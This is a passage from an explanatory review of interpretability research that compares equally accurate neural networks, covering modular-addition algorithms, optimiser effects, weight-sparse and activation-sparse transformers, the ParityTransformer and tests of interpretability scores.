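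Features that occur together very often can cause another kind of polysemanticity. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. It attributes polysemantic directions to frequent co-occurrence combined with the need to reconstruct activations accurately from few directions. If two features nearly always appear together, representing both with one direction uses fewer directions than representing them separately. Co-occurrence can therefore favour separate representations when it makes sharing a direction inaccurate, and joint ones when training penalises the use of more directions.

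Jermyn and colleagues found that L1 regularisation made neurons more monosemantic. This conflicts less with Lecomte et al. than it seems to, because the penalty also makes neurons more monosemantic in their network, although it preserves some collisions there. Without the penalty, nothing in that network favours the neuron axes, so one could rotate the hidden layer without changing the loss, and nearly every neuron would respond to nearly every feature. With the penalty, the formula implies that 384 of 512 features have their own neuron and the other 128 share 64 neurons, so about 86% of the neurons in use are monosemantic.

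Jermyn and colleagues' decoder has two properties that should make such collisions less stable. Its examples contain eight features on average, so sharing a neuron raises the loss. Its hidden neurons also pass through a ReLU and cannot be negative, so two features that share a neuron must both make it positive, and its value alone does not show which feature is present. This resembles the equal-sign case above, in which interference drives at least one feature away. These two properties may explain why nearly every feature in the most monosemantic decoder had its own neuron. An experiment could test this by separately varying how often features co-occur and the hidden activation function in one network.

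In a real network, it is hard to tell whether a neuron is polysemantic by chance or because there are too few neurons, since, as Shi and colleagues point out, its responses alone do not reveal the cause. The distinction matters because only chance polysemanticity has a monosemantic alternative of the same size and loss. Changing the network's width might help distinguish the two causes. In the model of Lecomte et al., doubling the number of neurons halves the number that features share by chance, whereas a shortage ends once every feature can have its own neuron.

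### Two algorithms for modular addition

Networks can also differ in the algorithm they use. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. They found two main algorithms, both of which start by placing the numbers on a circle.

The first, the Clock, adds angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The sum is 390 degrees, the same direction as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. To add angles, a network must multiply coordinates of the two points. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can perform this multiplication.

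The second, the Pizza, takes the midpoint of the two points. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. The network can double the angle with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. An absolute value takes only two ReLUs, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

The two algorithms give each possible answer c a different score for inputs a and b:

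Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The Pizza's extra factor is the distance from the centre to the midpoint of the two numbers. On the clock face, this distance is 0.26 for 10 and 3, and 0 for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a single circle is not enough to distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8.

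Networks solve this problem by using several circles with different values of w. Two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and with six it was 100%. A Clock network reached 100% with three. For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

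To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, the researchers mixed ordinary attention with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight regardless of the input. Networks with mostly ordinary attention tended to use the Clock, and those with mostly constant attention the Pizza, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention for the Clock to dominate, probably because the linear layers gain more from extra width than attention does. Some networks seemed to use a mixture of both algorithms.

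Every network in this comparison had a validation accuracy of 100%, but their losses could still differ. The Pizza gives a correct answer a lower score when the inputs are nearly opposite, so its cross-entropy could be higher even if the right answer always gets the top score. Changing the mixture of attention also changes the architecture, so the networks at the two extremes are not minima of the same loss function. The researchers also observed that small changes to the initialisation can lead to a different algorithm, and this is more relevant to the choice between minima.

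People can understand both the Clock and the Pizza, though Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza less intuitive. But only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and depth appears to make circles rarer, since only 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers used them. The other networks used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left analyzing these to future work. So most of the networks trained on this simple task did not use an algorithm that anyone had worked out.

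*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of the same procedure. In one of the Pizza networks, a group of neurons responded most strongly to numbers about four apart. Such a group narrows the answer down to evenly spaced candidates, and several groups with different spacings together identify one number. This is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. The paper finds the same pattern in a Clock network, so whether the two networks work differently depends on the level of description. The distinction may not matter for explaining why a network gives a certain answer, but it probably does for editing the network's weights.

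### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs match more closely but whose internal representations differ more. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so it draws a single picture, which shows its output for every possible input. Plotting each hidden neuron's activation as a picture also shows how the network builds up the final image.

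Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, an earlier experiment in which people picked images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that produced them. One of these networks produces an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network that computes the same function, and used gradient descent to train another network to produce the same image.

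The hidden neurons of the two networks looked very different. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. In an entangled image generator, for instance, changing a person's hair colour might also change the foliage in the background. The evolved networks were much less fractured and entangled. When the researchers varied the weights, networks with more orderly internals were much better at changing the underlying concepts in the picture.

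In this case, the networks have equal loss because they give the same output for every input, so the difference cannot come from errors that happen to average out. The converted network also shows that a layered network can have orderly weights, although gradient descent didn't find them.

But it is unclear what made the evolved network more orderly, because the two procedures differed in several ways. Evolution changed the connections as well as the weights, starting from small networks and adding to them over generations. It also selected each neuron's activation function from a set that included sines and Gaussians. A single neuron that applies a Gaussian to the horizontal position produces a symmetric pattern, which makes a symmetric object such as a skull much easier to draw. Some of the order may therefore come from the evolved architecture.

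The comparison also uses pictures that Picbreeder's evolutionary search had already found without a target image, whereas gradient descent had to match a given picture. The collection contains only pictures that small evolving networks can reach, which might favour those with simple, well-organised descriptions. The result does not show that evolution could find an orderly network for a picture chosen in advance. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms and second-order optimisers to produce fractured representations too when they pursue a single fixed objective. They do not claim that Picbreeder's search is better than ordinary training, and they describe pictures as a toy domain.

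The experiment is therefore good evidence that networks with very different internals can produce the same outputs, but weak evidence that gradient descent causes the disorder. A more controlled comparison would keep the evolved network's connections and activation functions, train it by gradient descent from many random initial weights, and count how often the solution is orderly.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such pairs of networks as equivalent on observed data but different under intervention. This matters when editing or retraining a network. The loss measures only the current outputs, so two networks with equal loss may respond very differently to the same change in their weights.

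### The optimiser

There is fairly direct evidence that different optimisers reach different solutions, but the comparisons do not hold performance equal. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed. A neural network's loss has many minima, and each optimiser takes its own path through weight space, so different optimisers can end at different minima. If there were a single minimum, all good optimisers would end there and differ mainly in speed.

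They describe training as a short early stage, in which the network moves between basins, followed by a much longer stage within one region. This suggests that an intervention meant to choose the minimum has to act early. They also argue that larger networks have many more minima, which makes gradient descent more likely to end near its starting point. If so, the initialisation should influence the solution more in larger networks.

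Optimisers differ in how they handle weights that affect the output together. Suppose the output is w₁ + w₂, both weights are 0 and the target is 1. Moving either weight to 1 would correct the output. An optimiser that estimates the best step for each weight separately may move both to 1, which makes the output 2. An optimiser that accounts for their combined effect would move each to 0.5. Pascanu and colleagues suspect that this kind of overshooting spreads what a network learns over more dimensions than it needs.

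The researchers tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits, using networks with one hidden layer. The networks learned three versions of the task in sequence, each with the pixels in a different order. The researchers compared Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for some of the interactions between weights, with plain stochastic gradient descent and with AdamW, which scales the step for each weight separately. In each of ten trials, the three optimisers started from the same weights. The researchers tuned the settings for each optimiser and used test error to decide when to stop training on each task.

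Shampoo gave the highest average accuracy over the three tasks because the network forgot less of the earlier ones. The network's hidden layer also had a lower effective rank, meaning its activations varied along fewer directions. In another test, networks learned the digits two at a time. The network trained with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, ended up highly accurate only on the last pair. The one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs, and its activations for different digits were less alike.

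Because the networks began at the same point, the optimiser must have caused the difference. But their final performance was not equal, and the researchers did not measure interpretability. A lower effective rank does not mean that neurons are easier to interpret. Rotating the hidden layer, as in the earlier example with French and dogs, can make every neuron polysemantic without changing the rank. A lower rank could even make neurons harder to interpret, since a network that represents the same number of features in fewer dimensions has to use more superposition. The lower similarity between digits is more encouraging, but it was measured on whole patterns of activation, not single neurons.

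Pascanu and colleagues' other example is closer to a property that interpretability researchers want. An existing method, Power-propagation, makes small weights hard to change, so that training relies on a few large ones. It replaces each weight θ by φ|φ|^(α−1), with α above 1, and trains φ instead. If α is 2, the step in θ for a given gradient is proportional to the size of θ, so a weight of 1 moves 100 times as fast as a weight of 0.01. Most weights stay close to zero, and one can delete them with little effect on performance. Pascanu and colleagues argue that an optimiser could produce the same effect without redefining the weights, by scaling each step by a power of the weight's size.

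This optimiser setting produces sparser networks with similar performance. However, training converges more slowly, and matching an ordinary network's performance requires careful tuning of α and the learning rate. The method therefore takes more compute but does not necessarily increase the loss. Sparse weights may make circuits smaller, but the example does not test whether people find the resulting networks easier to understand.

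Pascanu and colleagues allow that desirable solutions may sometimes have a higher loss. They suggest that people may break problems into reusable parts to cope with limited memory and computation, and that doing so can be worse for the objective at hand. Training a network to minimise a fixed loss would then do little to favour this approach. A modular network might adapt better to new tasks but have a higher loss on the original one.

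### Regularisation and random seeds

Stanley Ngugi's undated and unreviewed post *Motivation* compares several training choices in a network with more neurons than features, which maps 8 features through hidden layers of 12 neurons to 8 outputs. Some features tend to appear together. Ngugi compared an L1 penalty on the weights, which adds up their absolute values, with an L2 penalty, which adds up their squares. He also varied the starting weights, the noise and the activation function, with ten random seeds for each combination. To measure how far the learned features overlapped, he trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and compared the directions it found. The overlap score gives more weight to important features, and lower is better.

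| Starting weights | Noise | Penalty | Activation function | Overlap | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Bounded | L1 | ReLU | 8.70 | 0.0122 |
| Orthogonal | Bounded | L1 | ReLU | 8.11 | 0.0044 |
| Random | Heavy-tailed | L1 | ReLU | 9.11 | 0.0133 |
| Random | Heavy-tailed | L2 | ReLU | 8.35 | 0.0032 |
| Random | Bounded | L2 | GELU | 7.14 | 0.0024 |
| Orthogonal | Bounded | L2 | GELU | 6.49 | 0.0020 |

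The post's main claim is that L2 reduces overlap by 17.9% compared with L1. That figure compares the first and fifth rows, whose networks also have different activation functions. The third and fourth rows differ only in the penalty, and there the reduction is about 8%. In both comparisons, the L2 networks had a much lower training error, so the minima being compared do not have equal loss. The result could mean that the L1 penalty was too strong for the networks to learn the task well.

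The last two rows come closest to equal loss. They differ only in the starting weights, which are orthogonal in the last row to minimize the initial overlap between features. With orthogonal weights, overlap after training is 9% lower, and the training error falls from 0.0024 to 0.0020. The theory of Lecomte et al. would predict less overlap, since fewer features should compete for the same neuron. However, the overlap score varied by 9% to 23% between seeds, so with ten seeds per group, this drop could easily be due to chance.

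The measure is also rather indirect. The sparse autoencoder had 16 directions in a space of 12 dimensions, so they could not all be perpendicular even if the network kept its 8 features perfectly separate. The baseline networks scored 0.51 on a version of the measure that compares the overlap with random rearrangements, where 0.5 is chance level. Ngugi acknowledges that he did not check whether people would find the features clearer.

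As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have varied the optimiser, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) or weight decay in a language model and compared interpretability at matched loss. No one seems to have reported how much interpretability scores vary between language models that differ only in their random seed, either. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether a small gain comes from a new training method or from the seed. If scores typically differed by 0.05 between seeds, a gain of 0.03 in a single pair of runs would be weak evidence that the method helped.

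If interpretability varies widely between seeds, a developer could also choose among minima simply by training several copies of a model and keeping the most interpretable one with an acceptable loss. Training ten copies would take ten times the compute, which is practical for a toy network but not for a large language model. If the decisive differences appear early in training, the developer could stop the less promising copies then and use much less compute.

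## Language models trained with sparse weights or activations

In the toy experiments, researchers steered training by choosing the starting biases and learning rates. In language models, they have mostly changed the architecture or forced most weights or activations to zero, so that training can only reach sparse solutions.

An early attempt was the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022 as a replacement for the usual activation function. A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest number. SoLU multiplies each neuron's weighted sum zᵢ by the neuron's share:

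SoLU(zᵢ) = zᵢ · exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If four neurons have weighted sums of 4, 1, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If all four sums are 1, each output is 0.25. A strongly active neuron therefore reduces the outputs of the others, and a signal spread evenly over many neurons produces weak outputs. This favours concentrating a feature in one neuron during training.

According to a summary in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), SoLU increased the fraction of neurons that respond to a single understandable concept without sacrificing performance. That would come close to "no cost" in the strictest sense, since the number of neurons stays the same, although the activation function changes. But part of the gain may be only apparent, because SoLU can hide polysemantic neurons instead of eliminating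 them, as Korznikov and colleagues note and its inventors acknowledged. In the example, the output of 0.04 is small but not zero, and a later layer could restore it to about 1 with a weight of 23. Features can thus persist as weak signals that people miss if they look only at each neuron's strongest activations.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Later methods use exact zeros. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They still compute a gradient for every weight, so a zeroed weight can return if an update makes it large enough. Training starts with a dense network, and the number of nonzero weights allowed falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limit nonzero activations to about one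 in four.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string.

For each task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it. A node in a circuit is a single neuron, attention channel, or point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To delete a node, they fix its activation at its average over the training data. A pruning algorithm learns which nodes to keep by minimising a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes. In most of the experiments, the circuit has to reach a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the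 right answer a probability of about 86%. The interpretability score is the number of edges in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

The researchers then compared a sparse model with a dense model of comparable loss on the training data. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Deleting only a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

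The losses on individual tokens were strongly correlated between sparse and dense models, about as strongly as between dense models trained from different random seeds. That makes it less likely that the sparse models matched the dense models' average loss by doing better on some kinds of text and worse on others. But a correlation over all tokens mostly reflects which tokens are easy or hard for any model, and it could miss a rare feature that only the dense model had learned.

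### How a sparse model closes a string

The model's circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. For example, the model might have to close a string that opened with a double quotation mark.

1. The embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers, marks opening quotes in a few channels of the residual stream. Single and double quotes have different channels.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, so it records the type.
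3. An attention head in a later layer compares a number at the final token, the query, with a number at each earlier token, the key. The quote detector supplies the keys and the query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote.
4. The head copies a value from the token it attends to. The type neuron supplies the values, so the final token receives a positive number after a double quote and a negative one after a single quote. The output layer turns this into the matching closing quote.

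To illustrate the third and fourth steps with invented numbers, suppose the comparison gives the opening quote a score of 5 and three other tokens a score of 0 each. The softmax in the attention head then gives the quote a weight of about 0.98. If the quote's value is 1 for double and −1 for single, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs about 0.98 or −0.98.

The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit just by following the connections, without knowing the task in advance. They also found that some of the nodes, but not all, mean the same thing on other text. One node is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, but they say they picked it as a particularly clear example.

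In another task, the model must decide whether a list needs one or two closing brackets. A circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. If this explanation is right, the model should fail on long nested lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model did fail on such lists, and so did dense models of similar ability, whose circuits the researchers had not examined.

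The circuit is harder to isolate than the one for strings. Its main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components the researchers left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers chose the three tasks they analysed by hand for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. The examples show that parts of these models are understandable, but they are not a random sample of what the models do.

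### What the comparison held equal

The 16-fold difference is between models with comparable loss but not equal size or compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability.

The paper's text doesn't give the parameter counts of the sparse and dense models in the 16-fold comparison. Some sizes appear in OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the description of the released code, which was mostly written by an AI. Including zeros, the model with the string circuit has 118 million parameters, and the model with the other two hand-analysed circuits has 475 million. For the dense models, the description gives only relative widths (one, two and four times a base size).

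Much of the extra compute is needed because GPUs do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply whole blocks of numbers and can't skip zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The slower units can skip the zeros, but they are the better choice only when less than about 1% of the weights are nonzero.

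Sparse weights also can't speed up every part of a training step. For each weight matrix, a step needs three multiplications of similar size. The first computes the layer's outputs, the second passes the gradient back to earlier layers, and the third computes the gradient of the weights. Sparse weights can make the first two faster. The third multiplies the layer's inputs by the gradient with respect to its outputs. Zeros in the layer's weights don't make either of these sparse, so this multiplication stays dense and produces a gradient for every weight, including those at zero. Even if the first two took no time, a step would still take about a third as long as before.

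Better software could therefore make sparse models more efficient, and Gao and colleagues see considerable room for this. Requiring the zeros to follow a regular pattern that the fast units can use would at most double the speed. They do not expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency, even on special chips, because routing weights individually takes up chip space that a dense design can use for arithmetic. They conclude that such models are unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of the best dense models.

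### The frontier

The researchers also compared circuit size and loss across models of different sizes and degrees of sparsity. Making a model sparser without changing its total number of parameters made its circuits smaller but raised its loss. Models with more total parameters had smaller circuits at a given loss. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) draws the hopeful conclusion that larger models could be both capable and interpretable.

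This supports the claim that an interpretable model can reach the same loss with more resources, but it counts against the strictest claim, at least when interpretability is measured by circuit size. Apart from the limit on activations, a dense network of the same shape could have the same weights as any weight-sparse network. If some of the dense network's best weight settings were very sparse, and training could find them, forcing the weights to be sparse would not raise the loss.

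But training may be missing better sparse solutions, so some of the increase in loss may come from the training method. It leaves many neurons dead, meaning they never fire, and the researchers believe it could explore the possible sets of nonzero weights more efficiently. The experiment also tests only one kind of interpretable network. A dense network could have an equal-loss minimum with clearer neurons but no fewer connections, as the most monosemantic toy decoders did.

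In the experiments, enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its loss and its interpretability. Suppose a matrix has 40,000 nonzero weights. If it connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others, each receiving neuron has 40 incoming connections on average, but if it connects 4,000 to 4,000, each has 10. The larger network can still form every pattern of connections that fits in the smaller one, and many others. The additional parameters are all zeros, so in principle the larger model need not take much more memory, but current training methods must still compute gradients for all of them.

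Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it did not improve the frontier. Making the activations sparser helped up to a point, beyond which other settings could achieve both lower loss and smaller circuits. A developer who wants a small circuit at a given loss would therefore do better to use extra compute to widen the network than to train it longer.

So far, Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may always be useful, or that their models are still too narrow. The models' hidden layers have thousands of dimensions, whereas large sparse autoencoders have millions.

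Because sparse models are inefficient, they also tried using one to explain a dense model. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. In one test, they found the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. If the method worked more widely, a developer could keep the dense model's minimum and its low loss, and use the sparse model only to study the dense one.

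### Replication and single weights

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories instead of code. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss on two of three language tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names. On the third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. So the difference in circuit size mostly replicates. Drori also found that the pruned circuits sometimes work differently from the full model, which would make circuit size a less reliable sign that people can understand the model.

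One can also examine the weights without choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where this changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote short rules describing those places, such as "the token is a number between 200 and 300". The researchers tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't.

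Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring the weight only on tokens where the rule applies brings the loss to 0.001 above the original, which recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it only on the other tokens leaves the loss 0.0085 above the original, which recovers 15%. The score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.15, or 0.85. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The second condition excludes rules that apply everywhere, which could recover the whole effect without describing anything.

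| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. Under the strictest test, the proportion of interpretable weights was about six times as high in the sparse story model as in the dense one. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed, but most nonzero weights in both sparse models had no short description that held up under testing.

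These figures also do not compare minima with equal loss. Drori's two models have the same architecture, but only one has the sparsity constraint, and the frontier suggests that this constraint raises the loss. The code model and Pythia-70m also differ in training text. Judging a dense model by its individual weights may underestimate how well people could understand it, because its mechanisms may be spread over combinations of weights.

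### Sparse activations

Forcing activations to be sparse seems to require less extra compute. The sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues described earlier, with 8,192 neurons per layer and eight active at once, matched the loss of an ordinary model with 1,024 neurons per layer. It had small circuits as well as clearer neurons. For a prompt in which hungry Jack goes "looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability that the full model gave to "eat". In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, and the median was 12.

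At equal loss, the sparse model is larger than the ordinary one and needs more computation. The residual stream has a width of 256, and each neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight for each of these dimensions. Over five layers, the ordinary model's MLPs have about 2.6 million weights and the sparse model's have about 21 million. The sparse model must also compute all 8,192 weighted sums in each layer to find the eight largest. Even if it then skips the inactive neurons, its MLPs need about four times as many multiplications per token.

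Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons, and fitted their loss with

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons in a layer divided by 256, and K is how many of them can fire at once. According to this formula, doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and halving the number of active neurons raises it by about 1%. Going from 64 active neurons to eight therefore requires a layer 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. The researchers take this as a sign that highly sparse, interpretable transformers may not need to sacrifice performance.

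The figure of 2.3 is for going from one sparse model to another, whereas going from an ordinary layer to one with eight active neurons took eight times the width. At a fixed width, more active neurons always gave a lower loss, so here too the interpretable network has a higher loss than an ordinary one of the same size. Very wide layers also leave some neurons nearly unused. In the layer with 16,384 neurons and eight active, 22.9% almost never fired. All 35 models used the same random seed and learned from simple children's stories, so the exponents could be quite different for a larger model trained on ordinary text.

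The researchers also trained a narrower, dense layer to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This fits the theory that a shortage of neurons causes polysemanticity, because the dense layer had fewer neurons for the same task.

### The ParityTransformer

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, tried to make sparse activations computationally practical in larger models. Their ParityTransformer has a bottleneck before each MLP layer that represents the incoming activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set, and passes on only this representation. A sparse autoencoder produces a similar representation for a model that has already been trained, but the ParityTransformer uses its representation to compute the next step.

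Storing a million directions of 2,048 numbers each, at two bytes per number, would normally take about 4 gigabytes per layer, or nearly 100 gigabytes for 24 layers. Mack and colleagues avoid this by computing each direction from its position in the list. They write the position in binary, and the sign of each coordinate depends on whether a certain selection of the digits contains an even or odd number of ones. For example, position 5 is 101 in binary. A coordinate that uses the first and third digits is positive because they contain two ones, an even number, while one that uses the first and second is negative because they contain only one.

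The directions can be chosen so that any two are nearly perpendicular. For directions with 2,048 coordinates, the overlap is at most about 0.045, where 1 would mean they were identical. The model first compares its input with a small group of directions, picks the best matches, and then considers only the directions linked to them.

These directions are fixed before training, so they have no meaning at first. The researchers hypothesize that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will do, because the rest of the network learns to use them in an interpretable way. A direction can have a positive or negative strength, and the two signs usually stood for unrelated concepts, like the neuron in Lecomte et al. that takes the value 1 for dogs and −1 for aeroplanes. The researchers count the two signs as separate features, which removes the ambiguity for someone reading the model.

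To measure the trade-off, the researchers trained ordinary GPT-style models until their validation loss was within 1% of a ParityTransformer's. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation of a text, and LAMBADA tests whether it can predict the last word of a passage.

| Model | Training tokens | Validation loss | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParityTransformer, 1.3 billion parameters | 20 billion | 2.808 | 38.5% | 31.1% |
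| Same, with two extra training terms | 20 billion | 2.842 | 37.6% | 26.4% |
| Ordinary model, 1.3 billion | 3.0 billion | 2.828 | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| ParityTransformer, 203 million | 20 billion | 3.133 | 36.0% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary model, 203 million | 2.13 billion | 3.135 | 34.6% | 22.9% |

Mack and colleagues estimate that the larger ParityTransformer takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model of similar capability. They call this the interpretability tax. Most of the extra compute comes from training on 6.7 times as many tokens, and the rest presumably comes from more computation per token.

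The two large models are about the same size, but the interpretable one needs more training compute. The ordinary model stopped after 3 billion tokens and would almost certainly have reached a lower loss with all 20 billion. The interpretable model is therefore worse for the same training compute, and the table is not evidence that a network of fixed size can be made interpretable with equal loss.

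The second row suggests a further tradeoff. The extra terms reward features whose strength varies a lot and make the bottleneck reproduce its input more accurately. In pilot experiments, such terms improved some interpretability scores, but the model trained with them had slightly higher loss and did clearly worse on LAMBADA.

An overhead of 8 to 14 times is much lower than OpenAI's estimate of 100 to 1,000 times, but the two methods make different things interpretable. In a weight-sparse model, a researcher can follow single connections from one layer to the next. The ParityTransformer makes the inputs to its MLP layers easier to read, but the weights that process them remain dense. Mack and colleagues found that its features detected known concepts at least as well as those a sparse autoencoder finds in an ordinary model, and worked better for changing the model's behaviour. Their comparison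 doesn't establish whether the ParityTransformer's individual neurons are clearer.

### Mixture-of-experts layers as cheap width

If interpretable networks need more neurons, a mixture-of-experts layer can add them with little extra computation per token. It divides its neurons into groups, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few experts for each token. Suppose an ordinary layer has 4,096 neurons. A layer with 64 experts of 2,048 neurons each has 131,072, or 32 times as many. If the router selects two experts per token, only 4,096 neurons are active, so the layer does about as much arithmetic as the ordinary one, plus a little for the router.

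Korznikov and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts models routinely have layers 8 to 64 times wider without a proportional increase in compute. That range includes the eightfold widening that their own sparse model needed to match the ordinary one. If neurons added this way were equally useful for interpretability, the extra compute needed for an interpretable model at equal loss might be quite small.

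However, they report, citing other work, that the units these models activate remain polysemantic. The router selects which experts are active, but nothing makes the neurons inside them specialise. In the example, 4,096 neurons can still respond to each token, compared with eight in the sparse transformer. The results for ordinary wide layers are consistent with this, since width without sparse activations improved the neurons only modestly.

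Gao and colleagues classify mixture-of-experts models as dense because almost all of their weights are nonzero. They suggest combining mixture-of-experts with weight sparsity. Each token would then use only part of the network, which would reduce compute and might let a model keep more nonzero weights without mixing features.

Rare features make this width less efficient than it looks. A GPU has to load an expert's weights from memory before using them, and this takes the same time whether the expert processes one token or a thousand, so the arrangement is efficient only if many tokens in a batch use each expert. In a model with one neuron or expert for each rare concept, many of them would process a single token or none. Mack and colleagues give this as their reason for not using ordinary experts. The ParityTransformer organises its directions in a similar hierarchy but computes them as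 needed, so a rare feature has no weights to load.

A direct test would be to train an ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model with the same compute, stop them at the same loss, and score their neurons in the same way. The scoring would have to account for the router, because a neuron that responds to both French text and dogs when tested on every token would fire only for French in practice if the router never sent text about dogs to its expert.

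## Tests of the interpretability measures

Researchers who compare equal-loss minima usually rank them by a score, and the ranking helps only if people understand the higher-scoring network better. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two possible meanings of "understand" here. A model is simulatable if a person can step through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and intermediate step has an intuitive meaning. Circuit size roughly measures simulatability on one task, while single-feature scores and written descriptions concern decomposability.

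A network can be hard to follow as a whole even if each of its neurons is easy to interpret. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Likewise, replacing 1,000 polysemantic neurons with 100,000 monosemantic ones makes each neuron clearer but leaves far more of them to follow.

The most direct way to check a score is to give people two networks with equal loss and see which one they can explain, or whose behaviour they can predict on new inputs. Jermyn and colleagues did this informally when they tried to explain their own toy decoders and succeeded only with the monosemantic ones. This is some evidence for the single-feature score, but they had designed both the score and the features.

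### Neurons that respond to one feature

The single-feature score is computed for each neuron alone, so the decoder's 65 polysemantic neurons scored low, although their joint function is easy to describe. The score can also be too high, because it depends only on what makes a neuron fire. A neuron that fires only for French text gets the top score even if its outgoing weights are zero and it has no effect on the rest of the network. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that a network does not necessarily use a feature that people can describe well.

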